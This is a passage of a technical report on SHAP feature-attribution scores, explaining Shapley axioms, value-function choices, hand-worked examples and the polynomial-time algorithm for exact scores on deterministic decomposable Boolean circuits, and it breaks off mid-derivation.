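# SHAP scores as feature attributions: exact computation in polynomial time and known limitations

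## What is a SHAP score?

A SHAP score measures how much one input of a machine-learning model contributed to a particular prediction. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant's income, age and existing debts each receive a score, which is positive if the value raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this applicant and the model's average output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", and based the definition on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it.

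Most users get their scores from the SHAP software library, which usually estimates them. From 2020 on, theorists worked out for which models the exact scores can be computed quickly. Other researchers then studied exact scores on small models, which ruled out estimation error, and argued that some of these scores are misleading because a feature that alone decides a prediction can score zero.

### The prediction as a game

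A *classifier* is a function $f$ that assigns a class to every input. An input consists of values for $n$ *features*, such as income or age. Much of the theory concerns Boolean classifiers, whose features take only the values 0 and 1 and whose output is 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), but the same definitions work for a model that outputs a probability or a price. The *instance* $x$ is the input whose prediction is to be explained. SHAP scores are a local form of explanation, so they apply to one instance and can differ considerably for another.

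Cooperative game theory studies players who earn something together. In SHAP, the players are the features and the prediction is what they earn. A *coalition* $S$ is a set of features held at their values in the instance. A *value function* $v$ (some papers call it the characteristic function) gives each coalition a number $v(S)$, roughly the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. The full set of features $N$ therefore has value $v(N) = f(x)$, and the empty coalition has value $v(\emptyset)$, the model's average output, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value.

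Taking an average requires a probability distribution over inputs. The simplest kind is a *product distribution*, in which all features are independent. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) specify one by giving each binary feature its own probability of being 1. The probability of an input is then the product of the probabilities of its feature values. If every feature has probability 1/2 of being 1, all inputs are equally likely.

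### The Shapley formula and its axioms

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket holds the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, which is the change in value when $i$ joins. The fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the features join one at a time in random order. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ meet this condition, since the features before $i$ can be in any order and so can the features after it. With three features, for example, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature coalitions has weight 1/6, and the coalition of both other features has weight 1/3. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of joining. Lloyd Shapley,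 who devised it, described it in 1967 as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" (*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*).

The usual argument for this formula is that no other one satisfies a short list of requirements. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give four:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the whole amount to divide. For SHAP scores based on averages, that amount is the prediction minus the average prediction, $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]$.
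- *Symmetry*: two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

SHAP scores satisfy efficiency because, in any one order of joining, the contributions are the successive changes in value from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$. They therefore sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, and averaging over orders does not change that sum. The scores also satisfy the dummy axiom, since a feature whose contribution is zero in every order has an average contribution of zero. However, a score of zero does not prove that a feature is a dummy, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

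Additivity matters for models that combine smaller ones. If a model averages the outputs of a hundred decision trees, each feature's SHAP score is the average of its scores in the individual trees.

Shapley's own list had three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* states his efficiency axiom for any set $T$ of players such that no player outside $T$ affects the value of any coalition. The axiom requires the shares of the members of $T$ to add up to exactly $v(T)$, which implies the dummy axiom. If player $i$ is a dummy, both $N$ and $N$ without $i$ are such sets and have the same value, so $i$'s share must be zero.

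All of this fixes how to divide the value once the function $v$ is given. The axioms do not say which $v$ to use.

### Conditional, interventional and baseline SHAP

Defining a SHAP score requires choosing what stands in for the features outside the coalition. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares three options, under different names from those used here. The names and formulas below follow *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025). In the formulas, $z$ is an input drawn from the distribution, $x_S$ is the part of the instance in the coalition, and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside the coalition.

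*Conditional SHAP* uses

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The conditional expectation averages the model's output over the inputs that agree with the instance on the features in the coalition $S$. If $S$ contains only age and the applicant is 19, the average is over 19-year-olds, with the incomes that 19-year-olds have.

*Interventional SHAP* uses

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S; z_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

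Here we draw a complete input from the distribution, overwrite its features in $S$ with the instance's values, and run the model on the result. The incomes now come from applicants of all ages. This breaks the correlations between the features in $S$ and the rest, and can produce inputs that match no real applicant, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

*Baseline SHAP* uses one fixed reference input $z^{\mathrm{ref}}$ and no average:

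$$v(S) = f(x_S; z^{\mathrm{ref}}_{\bar S}).$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(z^{\mathrm{ref}})$, so they explain the difference from the reference input and not from the average prediction.

Conditional and interventional SHAP coincide when the features are independent. Learning the values of the features in $S$ then does not change the distribution of the others, so both formulas average over the same fillings and give every coalition the same value. Under a product distribution we can therefore speak of the SHAP score without saying which one we mean. The two generally differ when the features are dependent. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero to features that add nothing to the value function, but a feature that the model ignores can still add to the conditional value function. Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional SHAP can give an ignored feature a large score if it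 is correlated with one the model uses.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based work. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation as its value function, but the popular algorithms typically compute the interventional version, as Marzouk and colleagues point out.

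### A case worked by hand

Take the classifier $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$, which outputs 1 only if both features are 1. The instance is (1,1). The features are independent fair bits, so each of the four inputs has probability 1/4.

| Features in the coalition | Inputs still possible | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ | (1,0), (1,1) | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | (0,1), (1,1) | 1/2 |
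| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (1,1) | 1 |

With two features each weight in the Shapley formula is 1/2. Joining first, $x_1$ raises the value from 1/4 to 1/2; joining second, it raises the value from 1/2 to 1. Its score is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac18 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac38.$$

By symmetry $x_2$ also scores 3/8. The two scores add up to 3/4, which is the prediction, 1, minus the average prediction, 1/4.

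For the same classifier and the instance (0,1), which it rejects, the four coalition values are 1/4, 0, 1/2 and 0, and the scores are −3/8 for $x_1$ and +1/8 for $x_2$. Arenas and colleagues read a strongly positive score as a sign that the feature's value leans the classifier towards acceptance, and a strongly negative score as a sign that it leans the classifier towards rejection. This reading fits here, since $x_2 = 1$ raises the probability of acceptance when $x_1$ is not fixed and makes no difference when $x_1$ is fixed at 0.

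Baseline SHAP gives different scores for the same classifier. For the instance (1,1) and the reference input (0,0), the empty coalition and the two single-feature coalitions have value 0 and the full coalition has value 1, so each feature's score is 1/2.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a related example, $x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$ at (1,1), to show why an explanation has to consider all coalitions. Earlier general-purpose methods hid one feature at a time and recorded the change in the output. Hiding either input of "1 OR 1" leaves the output at 1, which would imply, wrongly, that neither feature matters. Over all coalitions, the average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed and 1 once either feature is fixed. Each feature therefore contributes 1/4 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so its score is the average of the two, 1/8.

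### From Shapley to SHAP

Shapley published his value in 1953 as a definition of the payoff a player can expect from a cooperative game. His 1967 paper applied it to simple economic models of ownership, production and exchange. Statisticians later used it to divide a regression model's goodness of fit over a whole data set, rather than a single prediction, among the model's variables.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to individual predictions. In 2009, they measured the worth of a coalition of features by retraining the classifier on those features alone, which required the training data and a new model for every subset. Their 2010 paper instead keeps the trained classifier and averages its output over all values of the missing features, treating every combination as equally likely. This is what is now called a SHAP score under the uniform distribution. In 2016, Datta, Sen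 and Zick independently proposed a very similar method as part of a framework for auditing algorithms.

Lundberg and Lee's contribution was partly one of unification. They observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction by a linear function of the same form,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Three of the six already used Shapley values. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the instance, and two techniques that trace a neural network's output back to its inputs, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Lundberg and Lee then proved that only one choice of the coefficients $\phi_i$ meets three conditions. Under local accuracy, the function has to reproduce the prediction when all features are present. Missingness gives zero to an absent feature. Consistency says that if a model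 changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every context, its score must not fall. The one choice is the Shapley value, and the proof builds on a theorem that Young published in 1985. A forerunner of the paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), still used the name "expectation Shapley values".

They left the computation largely open. Exact scores are "challenging" to compute, they wrote, and most of the algorithms they offered were approximations.

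### Why exact scores are hard to compute

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition, and $n$ features form $2^n$ coalitions. That is about a million coalitions for 20 features and about $10^{30}$ for 100. The value of a coalition $S$ is itself an average over all ways of filling in the remaining features, and there are $2^{n-|S|}$ ways if the features are binary.

Computer scientists consider a computation feasible if an algorithm can do it in *polynomial time*, and infeasible otherwise. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. For SHAP scores, the input describes the classifier, the distribution and the instance. Doubling the number of features $n$ multiplies $n^3$ by eight, but it squares $2^n$.

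A SHAP score is a sum with exponentially many terms, but for some models it can be computed without enumerating the coalitions. For example, in a linear model $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ with independent features, adding feature $i$ to any coalition changes the coalition's value by the same amount, $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, which is therefore the feature's score. Arenas and colleagues found a much less obvious way to avoid the enumeration for a large class of Boolean circuits that includes decision trees.

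Theorists can show that a problem probably has no fast exact algorithm by comparing it with counting problems. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979, contains problems that ask how many solutions there are when a computer can check each candidate solution quickly. The standard example is counting the assignments of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. A problem is *#P-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Researchers widely believe that no such algorithm exists, so they take a proof of #P-hardness as a sign to stop looking for a fast exact method that works on every case.

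The efficiency axiom connects SHAP scores to counting. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that subtracting the sum of all the SHAP scores from the prediction gives the model's average output. For a Boolean classifier under the uniform distribution, that average is the fraction of inputs it accepts. In the AND example, the subtraction gives 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, because one of the four inputs satisfies the formula. The same method would count the satisfying assignments of a complicated formula, so if counting them is hard, computing the scores must be hard too.

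### Exact scores and estimates

In practice, software mostly estimates SHAP scores. The SHAP library's documentation describes its central setting as the choice of "the algorithm used to estimate the Shapley values", and the user supplies background data from which the software fills in hidden features. SHAP's *API Reference* lists several approximations that work on any model, and faster methods for particular types such as trees and linear models. One option goes through all coalitions. According to SHAP's tutorial *Exact explainer*, the computation this option needs grows as $2^n$, and SHAP's documentation recommends it for models with fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background data. Its scores are exact for the background data supplied, which is usually a sample of some larger population.

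The simplest estimator comes from Štrumbelj and Kononenko. It draws a random order of the features and a random input, then replaces the input's values with the instance's for every feature that precedes $i$ in the order. It runs the model twice, with and without feature $i$ also replaced, and records the difference. The average of many such differences approaches the exact score. They calculated that, in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature bring 99% of the estimates to within 0.01 of the true value, regardless of the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. On synthetic data sets small enough to compute the exact scores, around a thousand samples per feature gave fairly low errors. Large inputs were slow to explain. On a data set of heart-rhythm records with 279 features, explaining one prediction of one model took more than an hour on a laptop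 of the time.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the task into a regression. It fits the linear function $g$ to the coalition values by weighted least squares, and a coalition of size $s$, other than the empty and the full one, gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the base value and the prediction exactly. With these weights and all coalitions included, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. In the AND example, $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 3/4$ and the two features are symmetric, so each coefficient is 3/8. With many features, the method uses only a sample of coalitions, and Marzouk and colleagues stress that the result has no formal guarantees.

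An estimated SHAP score can be off because the sample was small, and more samples reduce this error. It can also converge to a different score from the one the user wants. Lundberg and Lee's estimators may assume that features are independent, or even that the model is linear, to make the averages easier to compute. If the features are correlated, an estimator that assumes independence converges to the interventional score instead of the conditional one, however many samples it uses.

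Neither problem is evidence of a flaw in the SHAP score itself. A flaw in the exact score is different, because a better estimator would only approximate the flawed value more closely. In the rest of this report, "SHAP score" therefore means the exact value, not the library's estimate of it.

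## How can an exact SHAP score be computed in polynomial time?

*The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that computes exact SHAP scores in polynomial time, provided that the features are independent and the classifier is a deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuit. The algorithm works through the circuit from the features up to the output. At each gate it computes a short list of numbers, using only the lists of the gates directly below.

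### Deterministic and decomposable circuits

A *Boolean circuit* is a network of gates that computes a classifier's output from its features. Each variable gate holds the value of one feature, and each constant gate is fixed at 0 or 1. AND, OR and NOT gates combine these values, and the value of the top gate is the output. A gate can feed several others, so the circuit can reuse partial results.

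An OR gate is *deterministic* if no two of its inputs can be true at the same time. An AND gate is *decomposable* if the parts of the circuit that feed it share no features. A circuit is deterministic and decomposable if all its OR gates are deterministic and all its AND gates are decomposable.

These properties make probabilities easy to compute. If $A$ and $B$ are never true together, the probability of "$A$ or $B$" is the sum of their probabilities. If $A$ and $B$ depend on separate sets of independent features, the probability of "$A$ and $B$" is the product. Either rule can give the wrong answer when its condition doesn't hold. For two fair bits, adding the probabilities of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives 1, but $x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$ is true with probability 3/4. Multiplying the probability of $x_1$ by itself gives 1/4, but $x_1 \text{ AND } x_1$ is true with probability 1/2.

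Arenas and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with a classifier that accepts or rejects papers submitted to a conference. It has four binary features: whether the paper follows the guidelines (fg), has a deep theoretical result (dtr), proposes a new framework (nf) and has nice applications (na). The classifier accepts a paper if

$$\text{fg AND (dtr OR (nf AND na))}.$$

A circuit that copies this formula is decomposable but not deterministic, because a paper can have a deep result as well as a new framework and nice applications. The circuit that Arenas and colleagues use has an extra condition:

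$$\text{fg AND (dtr OR (NOT dtr AND nf AND na))}.$$

It accepts the same papers, but now no paper satisfies both sides of the OR. It accepts five of the 16 possible papers, namely the four with fg = dtr = 1 and the one with dtr = 0 and the other three features equal to 1.

### From a decision tree to a circuit

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature after another until it reaches a leaf marked accept or reject. Converting it into a circuit starts at the leaves, each of which becomes a constant gate. At a node that tests feature $y$, let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the circuits for the branches $y = 0$ and $y = 1$. The node then becomes

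$$(\text{NOT } y \text{ AND } C_0) \text{ OR } (y \text{ AND } C_1).$$

The OR gate is deterministic because $y$ cannot be both 0 and 1. The AND gates are decomposable because the tree does not test $y$ again further down the same path, where the answer would already be known. Each node adds the same small number of gates, so the conversion takes linear time.

The paper classifier could be a tree that tests fg, dtr, nf and na in that order and stops as soon as the outcome is certain. Converting this tree to a circuit and removing the unnecessary constants produces exactly the circuit above.

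The same conversion works for free binary decision diagrams, in which branches can merge again but no path tests a feature twice. An algorithm for these circuits also covers functions whose smallest trees or diagrams are exponentially larger than their circuits. An example for trees is the parity function, which is 1 if an odd number of features are 1. A decision tree for parity must test all $n$ features on every path, so it needs $2^n$ leaves. A circuit can build the parity of the first $j$ features from the parity $P$ of the first $j-1$, as $(x_j \text{ AND NOT } P) \text{ OR } (\text{NOT } x_j \text{ AND } P)$, which takes only a few gates per feature.

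### Grouping the coalitions by size

In the Shapley formula, the weight of a coalition depends only on its size. The individual values $v(S)$ are therefore unnecessary if we know their sum for each size,

$$H_k(f) = \sum_{|S| = k} v(S).$$

With $n$ features the possible sizes are 0 to $n$, so $n+1$ sums take the place of $2^n$ values.

To score feature $i$, the algorithm makes two copies of the circuit. In the first, $f_{i=1}$, it replaces feature $i$ with the constant 1, and in the second, $f_{i=0}$, with the constant 0. Both copies are still deterministic and decomposable. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is 1, and let $v_1(S)$ and $v_0(S)$ be the values of a coalition $S$ in the two copies. As long as $i$ is not in the coalition, its value in the original circuit is a weighted average of the two:

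$$v(S) = p_i\,v_1(S) + (1 - p_i)\,v_0(S).$$

This is the first step that requires independent features. If they were dependent, holding the features in $S$ at their actual values could change the probability that feature $i$ is 1, so the weight might not be $p_i$ for every coalition.

When $i$ joins, the value becomes $v_1(S)$ if the instance has $x_i = 1$ and $v_0(S)$ if it has $x_i = 0$. In both cases, subtracting $v(S)$ leaves a marginal contribution of $(x_i - p_i)\,[v_1(S) - v_0(S)]$. Adding these up by size gives

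$$\phi_i = (x_i - p_i) \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[H_k(f_{i=1}) - H_k(f_{i=0})\bigr].$$

Each copy has $n-1$ features left and therefore $n$ sums, so a score requires $2n$ sums. The only fact about the circuit used so far is that fixing a feature preserves its two properties. Computing the sums $H_k$ without listing the coalitions is the harder part.

### Computing the sums gate by gate

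Every gate $g$ is the top of a smaller circuit made up of $g$ and everything below it. Let $m$ be the number of features in this smaller circuit. The algorithm computes a list of $m+1$ numbers $\alpha_g^0, \dots, \alpha_g^m$ for $g$, where $\alpha_g^k$ is the sum $H_k$ for the smaller circuit, treated as a classifier of those $m$ features alone. The list for the top gate of the full circuit contains the sums that the score requires.

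The algorithm first replaces each AND or OR gate that has more than two inputs with a chain of two-input gates. It then fills in the lists from the bottom up.

A *variable gate* for feature $j$ has two possible coalitions. The feature's expected value is $p_j$ if the coalition is empty and the instance's value, $x_j$, if it contains $j$, so the list is $(p_j, x_j)$.

*Constant gate.* A constant $a$ has no features, so its list has the single entry $a$.

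*NOT gate.* Negation turns a coalition value of $v$ into $1 - v$. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ coalitions of size $k$, so if $g'$ is the gate below,

$$\alpha_g^k = \binom{m}{k} - \alpha_{g'}^k.$$

This rule holds for any circuit and any distribution.

*OR gate.* Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two gates below. Since they are never both true, the value of the OR gate is the sum of their values, 0 or 1, for every input. The same is then true of expected values and of their sums over coalitions:

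$$\alpha_g^k = \alpha_{g_1}^k + \alpha_{g_2}^k.$$

The algorithm uses determinism in this step. The rule also assumes that $g_1$ and $g_2$ have the same features below them, since otherwise their lists refer to different sets of coalitions. A circuit that meets this condition at every OR gate is called *smooth*. Smoothing a circuit means using an AND gate to combine each side that lacks a feature $y$ found on the other with ($y$ OR NOT $y$). The added term is always true, so it does not change the classifier, and it preserves determinism and decomposability.

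*AND gate.* Because $g_1$ and $g_2$ have no features in common, every coalition $S$ of size $k$ splits in exactly one way into a part $S_1$ from the features of $g_1$ and a part $S_2$ from those of $g_2$. Because the features are also independent, the expected value of the AND for $S$ is the expected value of $g_1$ for $S_1$ times that of $g_2$ for $S_2$. Adding up all the combinations in which the two sizes sum to $k$ gives

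$$\alpha_g^k = \sum_{k_1 + k_2 = k} \alpha_{g_1}^{k_1}\,\alpha_{g_2}^{k_2}.$$

This operation is a convolution, the same calculation as multiplying two polynomials whose coefficients are the entries of the lists. The rule depends on decomposability for both the unique split and the product of expectations, which also requires independent features.

### The scores of an accepted paper

The classifier accepts a paper that follows the guidelines (fg = 1) and has a new framework (nf = 1) and nice applications (na = 1), but lacks a deep theoretical result (dtr = 0). Arenas and colleagues compute the SHAP score of nf for this paper under the uniform distribution, where each feature is 1 with probability 1/2.

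The table gives each gate's list in the two copies of the circuit, with one entry per coalition size, starting at 0. Three features remain because nf is now a constant.

| Gate | Features below it | List if nf = 1 | List if nf = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fg | fg | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| dtr | dtr | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| na | na | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| NOT dtr | dtr | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| nf | none | 1 | 0 |
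| nf AND na | na | 1/2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| NOT dtr AND (nf AND na) | dtr, na | 1/4, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| dtr AND (na OR NOT na) | dtr, na | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| OR of the two rows above | dtr, na | 3/4, 3/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| top AND gate | fg, dtr, na | 3/8, 3/2, 2, 1 | 1/4, 3/4, 1/2, 0 |

The row for dtr AND (na OR NOT na) comes from smoothing. Without smoothing, the algorithm would add the list for dtr, which covers only coalitions without na, to a list that also covers coalitions with na. For nf = 1 and size 1, the result would be 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 3/2, because the first term would omit the coalition {na}.

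The top gate shows how the AND rule works. For nf = 1, a coalition of size 2 contains either dtr and na, which contributes 1/2 · 1 = 1/2, or fg and one of the other two, which contributes 1 · 3/2 = 3/2. The entry for size 2 is therefore 2. We can check the entry for size 1 by listing the three coalitions. The probability of acceptance is 3/4 if only fg is fixed at its actual value, 1/4 if only dtr is, and 1/2 if only na is. These add up to 3/2.

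Subtracting the two lists of the top gate gives 1/8, 3/4, 3/2 and 1. With four features, the Shapley weights for sizes 0 to 3 are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The factor $x_i - p_i$ is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the score is

$$\phi_{\text{nf}} = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac18 + \tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac32 + \tfrac14\cdot 1\right) = \tfrac{15}{64}.$$

The same procedure gives the other scores.

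| Feature | Value in the instance | Difference of the two lists | $x_i - p_i$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fg | 1 | 5/8, 7/4, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 23/64 |
| dtr | 0 | 3/8, 5/4, 1, 0 | −1/2 | −9/64 |
| nf | 1 | 1/8, 3/4, 3/2, 1 | 1/2 | 15/64 |
| na | 1 | 1/8, 3/4, 3/2, 1 | 1/2 | 15/64 |

The scores add up to 44/64 = 11/16, which is the prediction (1) minus the average prediction (5/16), as the efficiency axiom requires.

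Following the guidelines gets the highest score because no paper is accepted without it. New framework and nice applications have equal scores because they play the same role in the formula. The score of dtr is negative, although the paper was accepted, because the lack of a deep result lowers the probability of acceptance in smaller coalitions. Once the other three features are fixed at their actual values, dtr makes no difference, so its last entry is 0. Whether such a score is misleading depends on what a score should measure, which a later section discusses.

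The assumed probability of nf affects the score of nf only through the factor $x_i - p_i$, because the lists for nf do not involve that probability. If 90% of submissions had a new framework and nothing else changed, this factor would fall from 1/2 to 1/10, and the score of nf would fall from 15/64 to 3/64.

### The uniform distribution as a counting problem

The 2020 paper first presents a simpler version of the algorithm for the uniform distribution, in which the entry for $k$ in each gate's list is the number of accepted inputs that agree with the instance on exactly $k$ features. A variable gate has the list $(1 - x_j, x_j)$, and the rules for NOT, OR and AND gates are the same as before.

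For the paper above, the five accepted inputs agree with the instance on 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 features. The list of the top gate, for 0 to 4 agreements, is therefore 0, 1, 2, 1, 1. To get from these counts to the sums by coalition size, consider an accepted input that agrees with the instance on $\ell$ features. This input counts towards the value of a coalition exactly when the coalition lies within those $\ell$ features, and $\binom{\ell}{k}$ coalitions of size $k$ do. Writing $A_\ell$ for the number of accepted inputs with $\ell$ agreements, we get

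$$H_k(f) = \frac{1}{2^{n-k}} \sum_{\ell = k}^{n} \binom{\ell}{k} A_\ell.$$

For $k = 0$ this gives 5/16, the average prediction. For $k = 1$ it gives (1·1 + 2·2 + 3·1 + 4·1)/8 = 3/2, the sum of the values of the four single-feature coalitions (5/8 for fg, 1/8 for dtr, and 3/8 each for nf and na).

This shortcut depends on all inputs being equally likely. Under other product distributions, two accepted inputs with the same number of agreements can have different probabilities, so counting them is not enough. The general version therefore works with expected values from the start.

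### Running time

Smoothing is the simplest way to justify the OR rule, but it can be wasteful. In the method that Arenas and colleagues describe, the circuit can grow by a factor equal to the number of features. Shih, Beame and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits*, found a near-linear method for circuits whose AND gates all divide up the features according to one common scheme. Arenas and colleagues avoid the problem in their final algorithm, which takes the missing features into account without adding any gates. If $d$ features are missing below $g_1$, the always-true part that smoothing would add has the list $\binom{d}{0}, \binom{d}{1}, \dots, \binom{d}{d}$, since every coalition has value 1. The algorithm combines this list with that of $g_1$ by the AND rule, does the same for $g_2$, and adds the results:

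$$\alpha_g^k = \sum_{j} \alpha_{g_1}^{j} \binom{d_1}{k-j} + \sum_{j} \alpha_{g_2}^{j} \binom{d_2}{k-j}.$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of features missing below $g_1$ and $g_2$. In the example, dtr has the list (1/2, 0) and lacks one feature, na, whose list is (1, 1). Combining the two lists gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), as in the table.

Let $|C|$ be the number of connections in the circuit and $|X|$ the number of features, which is $n$ in the formulas above. A list has at most $|X|+1$ entries, so combining two lists takes on the order of $|X|^2$ multiplications. The number of gates is proportional to $|C|$, and the total running time is therefore

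$$O(|C| \cdot |X|^2).$$

For a circuit with 10,000 connections and 100 features, this is on the order of $10^8$ operations, compared with about $10^{30}$ coalitions. The bound is for one feature's score, so running the algorithm once per feature to compute all the scores multiplies it by $|X|$. The bound also counts each addition or multiplication as a single step. Exact computation uses fractions that become longer as the algorithm proceeds, but the total time remains polynomial.

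At about the same time, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing SHAP scores is essentially no harder than computing a model's average output, a result that also covers these circuits. Their method repeatedly calls a routine that computes averages, whereas the algorithm of Arenas and colleagues computes the score directly from the circuit.

Instead of storing one number per coalition size, *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) writes each Shapley weight as an integral over $t$, the probability with which every other feature independently joins the coalition. If the value of a coalition is a product of one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products, the sum over coalitions becomes the integral of a polynomial. Evaluating the polynomial at about $n/2$ well-chosen points gives the exact integral, apart from rounding errors. On a survival-analysis problem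 with 396,065 features, the exact version took about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor.

### Features with more than two values

The later paper by Arenas and colleagues extends the algorithm to features with any finite number of values, such as an applicant's age band or region. A variable gate now tests whether feature $j$ has a particular value $u$. The first entry in the gate's list is $p_j(u)$, the probability of that value, and the second is 1 if the instance has the value $u$ for feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. The rules for the other gates remain the same.

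To score a feature, the algorithm needs one copy of the circuit for every value the feature can take. In place of $(x_i - p_i)\,[H_k(f_{i=1}) - H_k(f_{i=0})]$, the formula then has

$$H_k(f_{i = x_i}) - \sum_u p_i(u)\,H_k(f_{i=u}),$$

which compares the actual value of the feature with the average over all its possible values. The number of copies is not a problem for the running time, because the input to the algorithm has to list a probability for each value anyway. The classifier's output must still be 0 or 1.

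Arenas and colleagues leave continuous features as an open question for circuits in general. For a decision tree with numerical thresholds, the intervals between thresholds can serve as a finite set of feature values, because the tree's output depends only on which interval each feature falls into. Such a tree may test the same feature twice on one path, which would break the conversion described earlier, but the tests leading to a leaf always combine into one range per feature. An OR over the accepting leaves, each written as an AND of these ranges, is therefore deterministic and decomposable.

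### Converting a neural network

Many classifiers are not circuits of this kind, but software can sometimes convert them. Computer scientists call this conversion *knowledge compilation*. It may take a lot of computation, but it is done only once and makes many later questions easy to answer.

Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, tried this with a binary neural network, whose inputs, connection weights and outputs each take only two values. Each neuron outputs 1 if enough of its inputs match the signs of their weights, a condition that a logical formula can express. Substituting the formulas of one layer into those of the next gives a formula for the whole network. In their example, three hidden neurons and an output neuron compute whether at most one of three inputs is true. Existing software converts the network's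 formula into a decision diagram, which translates directly into a deterministic and decomposable circuit.

For the experiment, they trained a network with 13 binary input features and 13 hidden neurons on California census data to predict whether house prices in a block were above average. The resulting circuit had 18,671 gates. Producing the formula took 1.3 hours, and the remaining steps in building the circuit took less than a second. They then computed all 13 scores for 100 inputs under the uniform distribution. This took 4.2 minutes with the circuit algorithm and 7.7 hours with the Shapley formula applied directly to the network. The scores were identical, as expected, since both methods are exact.

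The circuit was therefore about 110 times faster, or between five and six times faster if the conversion time is included. This comparison is with full enumeration, whereas most users rely on sampling methods. Enumeration was possible because 13 features give only 8,192 coalitions. The advantage should grow with the number of features if the circuit remains small, but this is not guaranteed, because the conversion takes exponential time in the worst case. The method makes the scores easier to compute but adds a conversion that can be hard, so it is worthwhile when a network can be converted and many of its predictions need explaining.

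*Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (Karmakar, Monet and colleagues, 2024) later adapted the same circuit-based approach to databases with uncertain entries, where each player takes part in the game only with a certain probability. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) replaced circuits with *tensor trains*, which represent a function of many features as a chain of small arrays, one per feature. It gives polynomial-time algorithms for interventional SHAP on tensor trains and on binary neural networks with a fixed number of neurons per layer.

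## Which classifiers allow exact computation, and which do not?

The circuit algorithm gives exact SHAP scores in polynomial time for one family of classifiers. For other models, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, if the features are independent, a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a model's expected output yields one for computing its SHAP scores, and vice versa.

### From expected outputs to scores

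One half of the theorem follows from the efficiency axiom, because the prediction minus the sum of the scores equals the expected output. The other half requires computing the scores from expected outputs alone.

As in the circuit algorithm, it is enough to know the sums $H_k$ of the coalition values for each coalition size $k$. Let $G$ be a function of $n$ binary features, and suppose for simplicity that every feature is 1 in the instance. Let $p_j$ be the probability that feature $j$ is 1. Van den Broeck and colleagues choose a number $z > 0$ and raise each of these probabilities to

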